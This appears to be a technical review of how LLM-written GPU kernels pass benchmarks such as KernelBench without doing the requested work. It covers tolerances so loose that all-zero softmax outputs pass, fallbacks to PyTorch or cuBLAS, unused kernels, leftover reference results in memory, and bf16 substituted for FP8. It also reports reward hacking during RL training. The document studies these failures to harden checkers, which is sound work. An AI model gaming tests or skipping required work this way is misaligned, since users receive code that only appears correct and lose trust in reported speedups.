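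Varying the shape of the test inputs can expose mistakes that one convenient size hides. Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* mentions missing tail masks. Kernels usually process numbers in blocks of, say, 256. If the total isn't a multiple of 256, the last block is only partly full, and the kernel needs a tail mask to ignore the empty places. Benchmark dimensions such as 4,096 and 393,216 are multiples of 256, so a kernel without the mask passes every time. Sarkar's checker generates several shapes for each operation while keeping related dimensions consistent, since two matrices can only be multiplied if the columns of the first match the rows of the second. It caught all 9 faulty kernels in a test set and passed all 15 correct ones, which is encouraging, though the set was small.

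*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests each kernel on combinations of shape, data type, memory layout and settings such as the dimension along which an operation works, and the kernel must pass every combination. The tests are this strict because a kernel must be able to replace an existing library function, which users may call with almost any shape. The paper describes its tests as complementary to hidden value distributions. The ReLU program supports this, because varying the shape can't replace testing negative inputs at the original shape, and negative inputs can't reveal a missing tail mask.

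Budanaz and colleagues avoid the dispute by giving each task a declared range of sizes and secretly drawing the test sizes from it. Kernel writers then know which sizes they have to support but can't rely on a single fixed size.

### The kernels that passed the hidden tests

Zhang and colleagues used their audit of 453 fast kernels to look for shortcuts that the hidden tests had missed. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reached these verdicts:

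| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither judge objected | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected | 8 |
| Both objected | 6 |

The researchers attributed most of GPT-5.5's 34 objections to unusual cases, such as kernels that treat undefined values differently from PyTorch. Of the six joint objections, they upheld four as hacks and cleared the two kernels with fixed loop bounds. These two false alarms are unsurprising because the judges were asked whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the tested shapes, which is a stricter standard than the benchmark's.

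The researchers counted only the four kernels that drew joint objections, which probably makes the result look better than it is. By their own account, the eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged contain incorrect algebra.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent in places. One passage reports six remaining hacks (1.3 percent), but the final count is four (0.9 percent). The paper attributes the 453 kernels to five models, although the study tested seven. On the leaderboard, the seven models' shares of tasks solved faster than PyTorch add up to about 767 kernels, far more than the 453, and even the five lowest shares add up to about 509. The audit seems to have covered only some of the fast kernels, so its percentages may not hold for the rest.

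#### Hinge loss: an average that hides the error

The hinge-loss kernel by Kimi K2.6 shows how random inputs can hide a plain error. The task has a table of predictions with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, and a list of 32,768 targets, each −1 or 1. For every entry in the table, the reference computes

max(0, 1 − prediction × target)

and returns the average, with one target for each column. The kernel assigns the targets to the rows.

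A two-by-two table shows the difference when both rows are (1, 0) and the targets are 1 and −1. The reference gives 0 and 1 in each row, for an average of 0.5. The kernel gives 0 and 1 in the first row but 2 and 1 in the second, for an overall average of 1.

In the benchmark's table, the predictions are random and unrelated to the targets. Whichever way the kernel assigns the targets, each one is paired with 32,768 independent predictions, and the differences almost cancel out across a billion entries. The gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1 / (√6 × 32,768), or about 0.00001. The tests allow a difference of about 0.002.

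The altered inputs do not help. Multiplying the inputs by 3 or 0.01 leaves the predictions independent of the targets. Negating every floating-point input has no effect, because predictions and targets both change sign and their product stays the same.

A different shape would have exposed the error. In a 32 × 32 table, the typical gap is about 0.013, more than six times the tolerance. With more rows than columns, the kernel would run out of targets. The square table is an especially bad choice here because it makes rows and columns interchangeable. Structured inputs, such as larger predictions in the columns whose target is 1, would also have exposed the error with the same shape.

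This kernel probably isn't a hack. In their discussion of remedies, Zhang and colleagues write that the model exploited its knowledge that the inputs were positive, but in their own case study they attribute the pass to averaging, and positive inputs play no role. The error also doesn't save time. PyTorch computes the loss in four steps, which together read or write the full table seven times, whereas the kernel reads it once. This accounts for most of the 8.3-fold speedup, and a kernel with the correct assignment would make the same saving. The list of targets is tiny by comparison, so the order in which the kernel reads it hardly affects the speed.

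#### Cumulative product: a correct kernel labelled as a hack

A cumulative product replaces each number in a row with the product of all numbers up to and including it. For example, the row 0.5, 4, 0, 3 becomes 0.5, 2, 0, 0. Once the product reaches zero it stays zero, so GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row, and stops as soon as the running product is exactly 0.

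When the inputs are between 0 and 1, the running product of each row's 32,768 numbers rounds to zero within about the first 150, according to Zhang and colleagues. The kernel therefore reads less than half a percent of each row and runs 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

The kernel stops its loop once the product reaches zero, and both judges called this a hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly argued that the kernel would fail on numbers of 1 or more. The product of such numbers never reaches zero, so the loop runs to the end. GPT-5.5's objection is correct, but it applies only when an infinite or undefined value follows the zero. PyTorch then returns an undefined value, while the kernel returns zero. For finite inputs, stopping early gives exactly the same result as running the full loop.

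Zhang and colleagues also write that the product shrinks to zero on all four versions of the inputs. This can't be right for the inputs multiplied by 3. The natural logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 3 averages ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the product tends to grow by around 10 percent per step. After some 900 steps it normally exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. The researchers confirm in a footnote that they dropped this case because its reference outputs were invalid, so the kernel was never tested on a product that grows.

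The kernel's speed depends on the data. On a row of numbers close to 1, it would have to read the whole row, and much of the 4.3-fold speedup could disappear. Whether that makes it a hack depends on the definition. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how AI agents optimise GPU kernels, includes an audit guide that defines generality by correctness and permits a different algorithm if it solves the general problem. Under the guide, the auditor should also name the property that a suspicious kernel exploits and explain why the inputs in normal use lack it. By this standard, the cumulative-product kernel looks like a legitimate optimisation, and the fault lies in the timing, which covers only inputs whose running product shrinks to zero. Timing the kernel again on numbers close to 1 would show how much of the speedup remains.

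#### The two other kernels

The remaining two kernels gained very little speed. One, by Gemini 3 Flash, had a speedup of 1.1. It has to scale a long vector to length 1. The vector consists of 32 shorter ones that already have length 1, so the kernel divides by √32 without measuring the total length. This is correct unless one of the short vectors is zero, which did not happen with the benchmark's random inputs.

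The other, by Claude Sonnet, sets the initial state of a recurrent network to zeros where the reference uses random numbers. After 512 steps, the initial state has so little influence that the outputs agree within the tolerance. The change made the kernel about 2 percent faster, and Zhang and colleagues consider the case borderline. The reference also contributes to the problem, since a network that starts from random numbers has no single correct output.

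### Withholding the test inputs from the model

Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt, but not the tests, for the four kernels they had classified as hacks. They removed the input generator and all settings from the prompt, leaving only the reference class and a comment describing the inputs in general terms, such as (batch size, sequence length, input size). They call this input-blind generation. The checker still used the full task file.

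None of the four faults reappeared. The new hinge-loss kernel assigned the targets correctly, and the new cumulative-product kernel used a general parallel method. This is weak evidence that the new prompt prevented the faults, because models produce different code on each attempt, and a bug like the one in the hinge-loss kernel might have disappeared with the original prompt too. To find out, the researchers would have had to generate many kernels with each prompt and compare how often the faults occurred.

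The method also requires someone to write the comment for each task by hand, and tasks with several inputs are difficult to describe automatically, so the researchers applied it to only four problems. It withholds the exact dimensions, which they consider essential for fast kernels. They report whether the faults returned, but not how much speed the new kernels lost.

As a compromise, the prompt could give the model the input shape and withhold only the values. GPT-5.5 could still have fixed its loop at 64 channels, but it would have had no grounds for assuming that ReLU's inputs were never negative. A model that recognises the benchmark may still recall or guess how the inputs are drawn. The checker would also still accept the same wrong program if a model submitted it, so changing the prompt can only supplement the hidden tests.

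## Wrong answers that fall within the error tolerance

KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. Softmax makes each row add up to 1, so the correct outputs average 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The checker allows an absolute error of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers (fp32) and 0.01 for the 16-bit format bf16. A program that fills its output with zeros gets every element wrong, but even the largest error is less than a tenth of the stricter limit, so the program passes.

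Martínez and Sorensen (2026) prove in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that this happens on every draw of the inputs. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e (about 2.718). The exponentials in a row therefore add up to at least 393,216, and no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The problem is the tolerance, which is far too coarse for numbers of this size. The task itself isn't degenerate, because the correct outputs change with the inputs and the largest is nearly e times the smallest.

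### Four tasks that accept zeros

The current check multiplies rtol by the submission's value, so a submission of zeros gets only the fixed tolerance, atol. It passes whenever the largest correct output is no bigger than atol. Agarwal and colleagues compared the largest correct output with atol for the first 60 Level 1 tasks and found that zeros pass on four tasks in bf16, and on two of those in fp32 as well.

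| Task | Largest correct output | fp32 (limit 0.0001) | bf16 (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00000402 | zeros pass | zeros pass |
| Frobenius norm | 0.0000398 | zeros pass | zeros pass |
| Minimum along a dimension | 0.0036 | zeros fail | zeros pass |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | zeros fail | zeros pass |

The Frobenius task divides a whole tensor by the square root of the sum of its squared elements, and the L2 task does the same for each row. In both, as in softmax, the outputs shrink as the tensor grows, so the larger tensors in KernelBench v0.1 weakened the correctness check on these tasks. The minimum task has small outputs because the smallest of many numbers between 0 and 1 is usually close to 0.

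Zeros would still pass the softmax task if the inputs ranged up to 10. Martínez and Sorensen suggest that they would fail, but the wider range would only mean that their proof no longer applies. For inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and c, where c is well above 1, the largest output is roughly c/393,216. This is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ when c is 10 and reaches 0.0001 only when c is about 40. The hidden tests of Zhang and colleagues multiply the inputs by 3 at most, so zeros would pass all four versions. Normally distributed inputs would produce a few outputs as large as 0.0006, so zeros would fail in fp32 but still pass in bf16.

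### Two wrong softmax kernels

Both incorrect softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found in their own results passed in bf16. The one with a 1.741-fold speedup applies softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row has 393,216 / 1,024 = 384 blocks, and the outputs in each block add up to 1, so the row adds up to 384 instead of 1 and every output is roughly 384 times too large.

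This kernel passes only because it is checked in bf16, where the error limit is 0.01. Each output is an exponential between 1 and e divided by a sum between 1,024 and 1,024 × e, so it lies between 0.00036 and 0.0027. The correct value is negligible by comparison, so the error is about as large as the output itself, and every element would have failed the fp32 limit of 0.0001.

The other kernel, with the 283-fold speedup, wrote 0.3 percent of its output, and each of its rows sums to 0.0026. Both figures are consistent with a kernel that fills one block of 1,024 places in each row, since 1,024 / 393,216 is 0.0026. If the sum is spread evenly over those places, each holds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the kernel would also pass in fp32. It must also have skipped most of the reads. Softmax has to read a whole row to calculate even one output, so skipping only the writes would save far too little time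 to explain a 283-fold speedup.

KernelBench's static checker, which scans the source code for calls to existing libraries, accepted both kernels because they make no such calls. Both kernels appeared in ordinary sampling, without any training that rewarded passing the test.

More ordinary bugs also pass the check on this task. Martínez and Sorensen report that KernelBench accepted a softmax kernel without a necessary synchronisation step, one that skipped half the output positions, and one that stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had maximum errors of 0.00077 and 0.00065, which would exceed the fp32 tolerance.

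### Measuring error against the size of the output

Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that don't depend on the scale of the output. With ŷ for the submission's output and y for the reference's, a kernel must satisfy both of these conditions:

‖ŷ − y‖_F / ‖y‖_F < 0.02

max |ŷ − y| / max |y| < 0.05

The first error measure, relative Frobenius error, divides the square root of the sum of squared errors by the square root of the sum of squared reference values. The second divides the largest error by the largest reference value. An all-zero output scores exactly 1 on both, regardless of the size of the correct outputs.

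Two further checks test the output's structure. The first compares the fraction of the output that the kernel wrote with the fraction of nonzero values in the reference, because a correct ReLU output or triangular matrix contains many zeros. The second tests invariants, properties that every correct output must have, such as softmax rows that sum to 1 or normalised vectors of length 1.

The table shows the results of these checks for several wrong softmax kernels. Apart from the reported row sums and the 0.3 percent, the values are estimates for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

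| Kernel | Relative Frobenius error | Scaled maximum error | Nonzero outputs | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax on blocks of 1,024 | about 383 | about 400 | 100% | 384 |
| Only 0.3% written | about 1 | about 1 | 0.3% | 0.0026 |
| Values shifted by one place | 0.39 | 0.63 | 100% | about 1 |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | 0.28 | 0.37 | 100% | 1 |

The block-by-block kernel writes its whole output and passes the fraction test, so Agarwal and colleagues are not quite right that any one of their checks would have caught both of their kernels. An invariant is also easy to satisfy on purpose, although they write that it can't be satisfied by accident. For example, a program that writes 1/393,216 everywhere has perfect row sums without reading its input. The two error measures catch all five kernels.

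The check needs both the Frobenius error and the scaled maximum error because each misses some wrong answers that the other catches. The Frobenius error averages over the whole tensor, so a kernel could leave out 0.04 percent of the softmax outputs, about 640,000 numbers, and stay within the limit of 0.02, but the scaled maximum error would detect the missing outputs. With normally distributed inputs, the largest softmax output is more than 200 times the average, so a kernel that returned zero for everything below 5 percent of the largest value would pass the maximum test with 99.9 percent of its outputs missing. Its Frobenius error would be about 0.9.

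Neither measure makes up for poorly chosen inputs. When Zhang and colleagues multiply the inputs by 0.01, all the exponentials in a row are nearly equal. The program that writes 1/393,216 everywhere is then off by only about 0.3 percent and passes both tests.

Dividing each error by its own reference value would be stricter, but it exaggerates errors where the correct value is almost zero. When Agarwal and colleagues tried a relative error with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹², three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

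The researchers also repeated the original fault when they built DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 kernel tasks from recommendation systems. In their first draft, some lookup tables had starting values so small that one task's largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the bf16 tolerance. An output of all zeros would have narrowly failed, but outputs a fifth of the correct size would have passed. After they corrected the scale, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. A benchmark designer can calculate this ratio for every task before testing any model.

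### A kernel that read stray memory

The company Wafer found a similar gap on an AMD GPU. Its *Case Study* (2026) describes an AI agent's kernel that combined a matrix multiplication, dropout and softmax, and ran 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel kept each row of 16,384 numbers in the GPU's on-chip memory, and a row filled all 65,536 bytes that the hardware allows. The kernel also reserved two arrays of 128 bytes each, which put it 256 bytes over the limit.

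The AMD software in use at the time launched the kernel anyway. The kernel returned meaningless numbers after 0.020 milliseconds, less time than the GPU would need just to read the weight matrix. The correct outputs averaged about 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001, so the meaningless ones passed. Wafer noticed only because the speedup looked wrong. In a manual retest, the kernel passed the company's existing defences again.

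Wafer then added a check that runs the kernel several times with the same inputs and random seed and requires bit-identical outputs. The stray memory held different values between runs, so the kernel failed the check. The company also clears cached GPU memory between runs, since leftover data could make wrong outputs match. A newer version of AMD's software does not launch the kernel at all.

The kernel's source code is written to do the whole computation, although the company presents the case as reward hacking. The extra 256 bytes look more like a mistake in calculating the memory budget than a way to avoid work.

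A repeat-run check can't catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as the block-by-block softmax. It can also reject correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a parallel sum may add its terms in a different order on each run, which can change the last digits. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) nevertheless counts a kernel as wrong, whatever the tolerance, if its answers vary between runs, if it crashes, or if it returns an ordinary number where the reference gives an undefined one. By this standard, 39.5 percent of the accepted kernels it examined were wrong. A fairer test for kernels that are allowed to vary would require repeated outputs to agree within the expected rounding error.

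### Why the tolerance can't simply be lowered

The absolute tolerance would have to fall below 4 × 10⁻⁶ to reject an output of all zeros on the softmax task. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives the default in PyTorch's own tests as 10⁻⁵, which is still too loose. But some correct kernels for other tasks already fail at 10⁻⁴.

Rounding errors build up in long sums. An fp32 operation can introduce a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of n terms, the worst-case error is roughly n × u times the sum of the terms' absolute values. Individual errors tend to cancel, so the typical error grows only with √n. For a million terms, the worst case is 6 percent and the typical error about 0.006 percent. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result may be tiny while the error stays the same size, so no relative tolerance covers every case.

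Zhang and colleagues used the √n rule to justify their tolerance of 0.001, but they took u to be 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2⁻²³, twice the correct value. Their estimate of the total error should therefore be closer to 0.0003 than 0.0006. That is still above 0.0001, so their conclusion holds.

Martínez and Sorensen report that a textbook kernel that adds its products from left to right failed KernelBench's matrix-vector task, with a largest difference of 53.5 from PyTorch. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost in each addition and puts them back in the next one, the difference fell to about 0.03.

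They describe the correct outputs as "of order one", which would make an error of 53.5 absurd, but each output is a sum of 1,048,576 products. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as is usual in KernelBench, the outputs average about 262,000. Neighbouring fp32 numbers just above that value are 0.03 apart, which matches the difference that remained. An error of 53.5 would be about 0.02 percent, twice what a tolerance of 0.0001 allows. Kahan summation is nearly exact, so its agreement with PyTorch suggests that PyTorch's answer was accurate and the textbook kernel's was not. Whether to reject the textbook kernel depends on whether users can accept an error of 0.02 percent.

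A kernel's number format can affect its error as much as its order of addition does. Martínez and Sorensen tested five matrix multiplications written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, and all five failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. By default, Triton multiplies fp32 numbers in a faster format called TF32, which keeps only 10 of the 23 bits after the leading digit. At full precision, all five passed at 0.0001 but ran much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues time PyTorch with TF32 enabled, so it would be unfair to deny submissions the same format.

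### When the kernel skips the required precision

If the error tolerance is loose enough to accept ordinary summation, a kernel can pass without using the more accurate method a task specifies. One task in Arledge's *KernelBench-Hard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write GPU kernels, is to write a softmax with Kahan summation, which compensates for rounding error. Agents that leave out the compensation still pass, and their kernels run about twice as fast. Arledge documented this fault when publishing the task, noting that the inaccuracy appears only at extreme magnitudes that the test inputs never reach.

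The scaled error measures wouldn't detect the missing compensation here. In a plain sum of 100,000 positive terms, the typical relative error is about 0.002 percent, a thousandth of the 2 percent that the Frobenius test allows. Detecting the omission requires different inputs.

Suppose one number in a row is 17 higher than all the others. Softmax programs normally subtract the largest number first, so the largest exponential is 1 and each of the others is e⁻¹⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Adding so small a number to 1 in fp32 gives 1 again. With a million such terms, the correct total is 1.04, but a plain sum that starts with the 1 stays at 1. The largest output is then 1 instead of 0.96, an error that exceeds even KernelBench's original tolerance.

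A parallel kernel would probably lose much less accuracy, because most threads add up small terms separately before combining their totals. Compensation may therefore help little on a GPU, even for this row. A task designer who wants better accuracy can test for it with inputs like these, but comparing outputs is the wrong way to test whether a model can write Kahan summation.

### How a stricter tolerance raises the average speedup

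When Zhang and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5 solved fewer Level 1 tasks, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average covers only tasks with a correct kernel, so it rose because the stricter check excluded many slow kernels, not because the kernels became faster.

| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Speedup | Correct at 0.0001 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
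| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85 | 83% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46 | 71% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0.58 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32 | 72% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 0.55 | 75% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 0.29 | 73% | 0.57 |

The geometric mean rose from 0.90 over 99 tasks to 1.25 over 83, so the 16 removed kernels must have averaged at most about 0.16, or about six times slower than PyTorch. Tightening the tolerance also moves Claude Opus 4.7 from well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to level with it, although Opus solves fewer tasks.

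The researchers say the lost tasks involve large reductions, and name layer normalisation, batch normalisation and softmax. The softmax task can't be one of them, because its outputs are so small that even zeros would pass. Some of the lost tasks may be matrix multiplications. If the reference also ran in TF32 during the correctness check, an accurate fp32 kernel could differ from it by more than 0.0001, and such a kernel would also be much slower than PyTorch's TF32 version. A list of the 16 tasks would show whether any are matrix multiplications.

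A benchmark can avoid the selection effect by averaging over the same tasks at every tolerance, for instance by giving failed tasks a fixed low score. The fast_p metric is similar, since failed tasks count against the total.

### Setting a separate limit for each output

Shi shows that one kernel may need very different tolerances on different inputs, using the bf16 gradient calculation for RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by the square root of its mean square. On normally distributed inputs, correct versions agree with PyTorch when atol and rtol are both 0.00625. On rows close to zero, they need 0.125, twenty times as much, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies every rounding error. A tolerance wide enough for those rows will miss many faults on ordinary ones.

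The reference may also be less accurate than the kernel being tested, in which case a tight tolerance would reject the better answer. In one RMSNorm gradient, a 64-bit calculation gave about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bf16 reference returned 0.0018158, an error of 24 percent.

Developers tend to respond to false alarms by relaxing the test. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. A test in the vLLM library set both the absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol) to 0.5 for most cases, and it missed a bug that corrupted outputs by using the wrong memory position.

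The alternative is to calculate how much error a correct kernel could make on the given input. The tester writes a reference that specifies the number format of every step. Shi's tool, numoracle, runs it in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error that each step could add, so every output element gets its own error limit. In the main experiments, none of 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs caused a false alarm. On one of the GPUs, the tool caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

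Even carefully tuned fixed tolerances caught fewer faults than the calculated limits. Shi tried 400 ways of setting fixed tolerances for kernels from the Liger library. Among those with at most 1 percent false alarms on every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 planted faults, while the calculated limits caught 50. Tolerances based on the errors of earlier correct runs also did badly, and one version rejected 31 to 41 percent of later correct runs.

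The method behind these limits assumes by default that rounding errors average out to zero, which can fail on structured inputs such as tensors of identical values. A stricter mode drops this assumption but misses more faults. The method also requires a specification of where a kernel may round. KernelBench leaves that choice to the kernel's author, so to use the method it would have to specify which number formats are acceptable and whether TF32 is one of them.

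AMD developers have proposed a simpler rule, which Shi quotes. It would replace a fixed atol of 100 in some of their tests with a value based on the largest reference output, the number formats and the length of the sum. With a safety factor of 1, it would set atol for the bf16 softmax task at about 9 × 10⁻⁸, assuming the kernel adds in fp32. An output of all zeros would fail by a wide margin. The rule is less precise than separate limits because it applies one atol to the whole tensor, but it would be easy to add to an existing benchmark.

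### What accepted errors do inside a model

In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) examined how much error a user can tolerate. They swapped 1,160 published kernels, all of which had passed at KernelBench's current tolerances, into 13 working AI models, one operation at a time. In 55 percent of 2,739 comparisons, at least one of the model's final answers changed.

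Most of these changes were harmless. The median replacement changed 0.07 percent of answers, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point in 94.7 percent of comparisons. When few answers changed, nearly all the changes occurred where the model's top two options had nearly equal scores. Replacements in the bf16 number format changed more answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the typical bf16 replacement changed between 14 and 33 percent of the language models' answers, but the models' median accuracy moved by 0.3 points or less. Requiring unchanged answers would therefore reject many useful kernels.

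In 11 comparisons, however, accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst, Google's Gemma-4-E4B dropped from 67.0 to 5.5 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In a similar fp16 case, two kernels for the model's last layer left 840 of 1,000 questions with infinite or undefined scores, while a third accepted kernel for the same layer changed nothing.

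These collapses probably have little to do with ordinary rounding, whose effect should vary with the number format. In the image classifier ConvNeXT, two kernels cut accuracy by about 52 points in fp32, fp16 and bf16 alike, although bf16 rounds 65,536 times more coarsely than fp32. Wang and colleagues found that these kernels divided the work among threads differently from a third kernel that worked, but they did not establish why this mattered. A tighter tolerance on the original test inputs might not have exposed the fault.

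To study the size of errors separately, the researchers also added random noise to the output of one operation at a time. In Gemma-4-12B running in fp16, noise of up to 0.01 per element after a normalisation step changed 73.6 percent of MMLU answers and lowered accuracy by 47 points. The same noise in the last layer changed no answers. The study did not test different tolerances or identify a safe one, but these results make it unlikely that a single absolute tolerance would suit every kernel.

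## Correct outputs produced without the work that was asked for

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models in KernelBench to replace PyTorch's implementations with custom kernels, but the checker compares only numerical outputs. A submission can therefore pass with a single call to PyTorch's own matrix multiplication. The reference makes the same call, so the two outputs agree on every input. A tighter tolerance would still accept this submission and might reject genuine custom kernels.

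### Library calls, unused kernels and leftover results

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Kevin*, when they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write CUDA kernels. In early experiments, a small model's submissions often fell back on PyTorch. Some copied the reference outright. Others contained a faulty kernel and switched to PyTorch when it failed, or inherited the reference's code under a new name. On Level 2 tasks, a larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote kernels for steps that take little compute, such as ReLU, but left the convolution, the step most worth speeding up, to PyTorch.

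Some submissions include a kernel that does none of the requested computation. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a layer normalisation program that defines a kernel but never calls it. In an example from *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the kernel runs, but it only copies the result of a matrix multiplication that PyTorch has already done.

A submission can also pass because the reference solution left its answer in memory. PyTorch often reuses a block of GPU memory without clearing it, so if the reference ran just before the submission, the submission's newly allocated output may already hold the right answer. The submission can then pass whether it skips work deliberately or because of a bug. Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could compute only part of its output and still pass, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists submissions that compute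 nothing.

Baronio and colleagues fix this fault in the checker by running the submission before the reference, so the reference's answer to the current inputs is not yet in memory. In later trials, memory may still hold an answer from an earlier trial, but the inputs have changed, so that answer is wrong unless the task's output barely varies.

### Why a copy of PyTorch earns a high reward

In Kevin's training, an incorrect kernel scored 0 and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. A copy of the reference runs at PyTorch's speed and would score 1.3, more than the 0.8 for a kernel written for the task that ran at half that speed.

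The training method can magnify this advantage. In the single-turn version, it scores 16 attempts at the same task, subtracts the mean from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If eight attempts pass with equal scores, each gets an adjusted score of 1. If one copy passes and the other 15 attempts fail, the copy gets √15, or about 3.9, whatever its raw score, so a model too weak to write working kernels learns mostly from its copies.

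Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model and gave zero reward to submissions that used forbidden PyTorch operations. The model solved 56 percent of the test tasks before training and 82 percent after. They did not publish shortcut counts with and without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

### How a slow baseline rewards a library call

PyTorch multiplies matrices by calling cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library, and a submission can call the same library. In KernelBench's original set-up, PyTorch made this call in full fp32 precision, while a submission could use the faster TF32 format. If a multiplication takes 8 milliseconds in fp32 and 2 in TF32, the submission gets a speedup of 4, although any PyTorch user could get the same gain by changing one setting. With that setting on, the PyTorch reference also takes 2 milliseconds and the speedup is 1.

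When Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the reference and added their hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup over all three levels fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On Level 2, the TF32 change alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. On 59 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup because of the TF32 change.

Measuring speedup against a faster baseline removes the credit for a library call without restricting which methods models can use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises models that use cuBLAS. But the correction is blunt, because on any given task it divides every kernel's speedup by the same factor, including kernels written from scratch.

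#### Did the submissions also run in TF32?

Two of the paper's case studies suggest that the figure of 0.88 may be too low. The printed code for Gemini 3 Flash's version of a small neural network contains only PyTorch operations and no custom kernel. It should run at about PyTorch's speed, yet its speedup is 0.26. The paper attributes the slowdown to copying the weights and losing an optimised PyTorch routine. But the code rearranges the weights when it creates the network, before the timed run, and it still uses cuBLAS for the multiplications.

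In the other case, GPT-5.5 leaves a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and combines the four steps after it into one kernel. The paper estimates that PyTorch needs 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 milliseconds for the four later steps. At the reported speedup of 0.21, the submission would have taken about 4.5 milliseconds, far longer than the paper's explanation can account for.

Both results would make sense if the submissions ran with TF32 off while the reference ran with it on. That would fit the paper's description of its correction as substituting a new baseline time in the existing pipeline. If that is what happened, the correction made the comparison unfair to the submissions instead of the reference, and running both programs with the same setting would fix it.

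The paper's bf16 results avoid this problem, because PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix units for bf16 by default. In bf16, GPT-5.5 averages 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3. Multiplication takes less time in bf16, so combining the remaining steps saves a larger share of the total. These averages can't be compared directly with the fp32 ones, because the model wrote new kernels and solved fewer tasks (84.5 percent of Level 2 instead of 99). They are still good evidence that the model can beat PyTorch even when the baseline isn't slow.

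#### PyTorch with its compiler on

PyTorch can also compile a program, automatically combining many of its operations. Zhang and colleagues use uncompiled PyTorch, partly because the compiler fails on some models and partly to stay close to the original protocol.

The choice of reference makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues measured the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6 percent against ordinary PyTorch to 3.6 percent against compiled PyTorch, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 26.7 to 3.0 percent. A reported speedup means little unless the benchmark also specifies the reference's number format and whether it is compiled.

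### An 8-bit multiplication done in 16 bits

Agents still skipped the intended work on Arledge's *KernelBench-Hard*, even though it avoids the problem of a slow baseline by scoring kernels against the hardware's peak. For each input size, it divides a kernel's speed by the GPU's maximum, then takes the geometric mean of the results.

One of the original seven tasks is a matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Recent NVIDIA GPUs multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as bf16 numbers, and the task was meant to test whether an agent could write a kernel that uses this speed. Agents could instead do the multiplication in bf16, and the checker accepted the result.

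Comparing outputs is a poor way to detect a kernel that multiplies in bf16 when the task asked for FP8. The task's version of FP8, called E4M3, keeps 3 bits after the leading digit, and bf16 keeps 7. If the inputs are already FP8 numbers, bf16 can represent them all exactly, so both kernels multiply the same values. If the kernel has to round the inputs itself, E4M3 can change a number by up to about 6 percent and bf16 by up to about 0.4 percent. The bf16 kernel's output would then be closer to a high-precision reference, and a tighter tolerance would reject the intended solution first. A reference that rounds to FP8 might reveal the missing rounding, but an agent could add that step and still multiply in bf16. A call to a vendor's FP8 routine would be just as hard to detect from the output, and it would use the intended arithmetic.

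According to the benchmark's documentation, the bf16 kernels reach about 80 to 90 percent of peak, but its scoring formula uses the FP8 peak, and bf16 should reach at most about half of that. The 80 to 90 percent may refer to the bf16 peak instead. If the formula does use the FP8 peak, a bf16 kernel could score no more than about 0.5. This would limit the benefit of the shortcut, but an agent whose FP8 kernel reached only 0.3 would still gain by switching to bf16.

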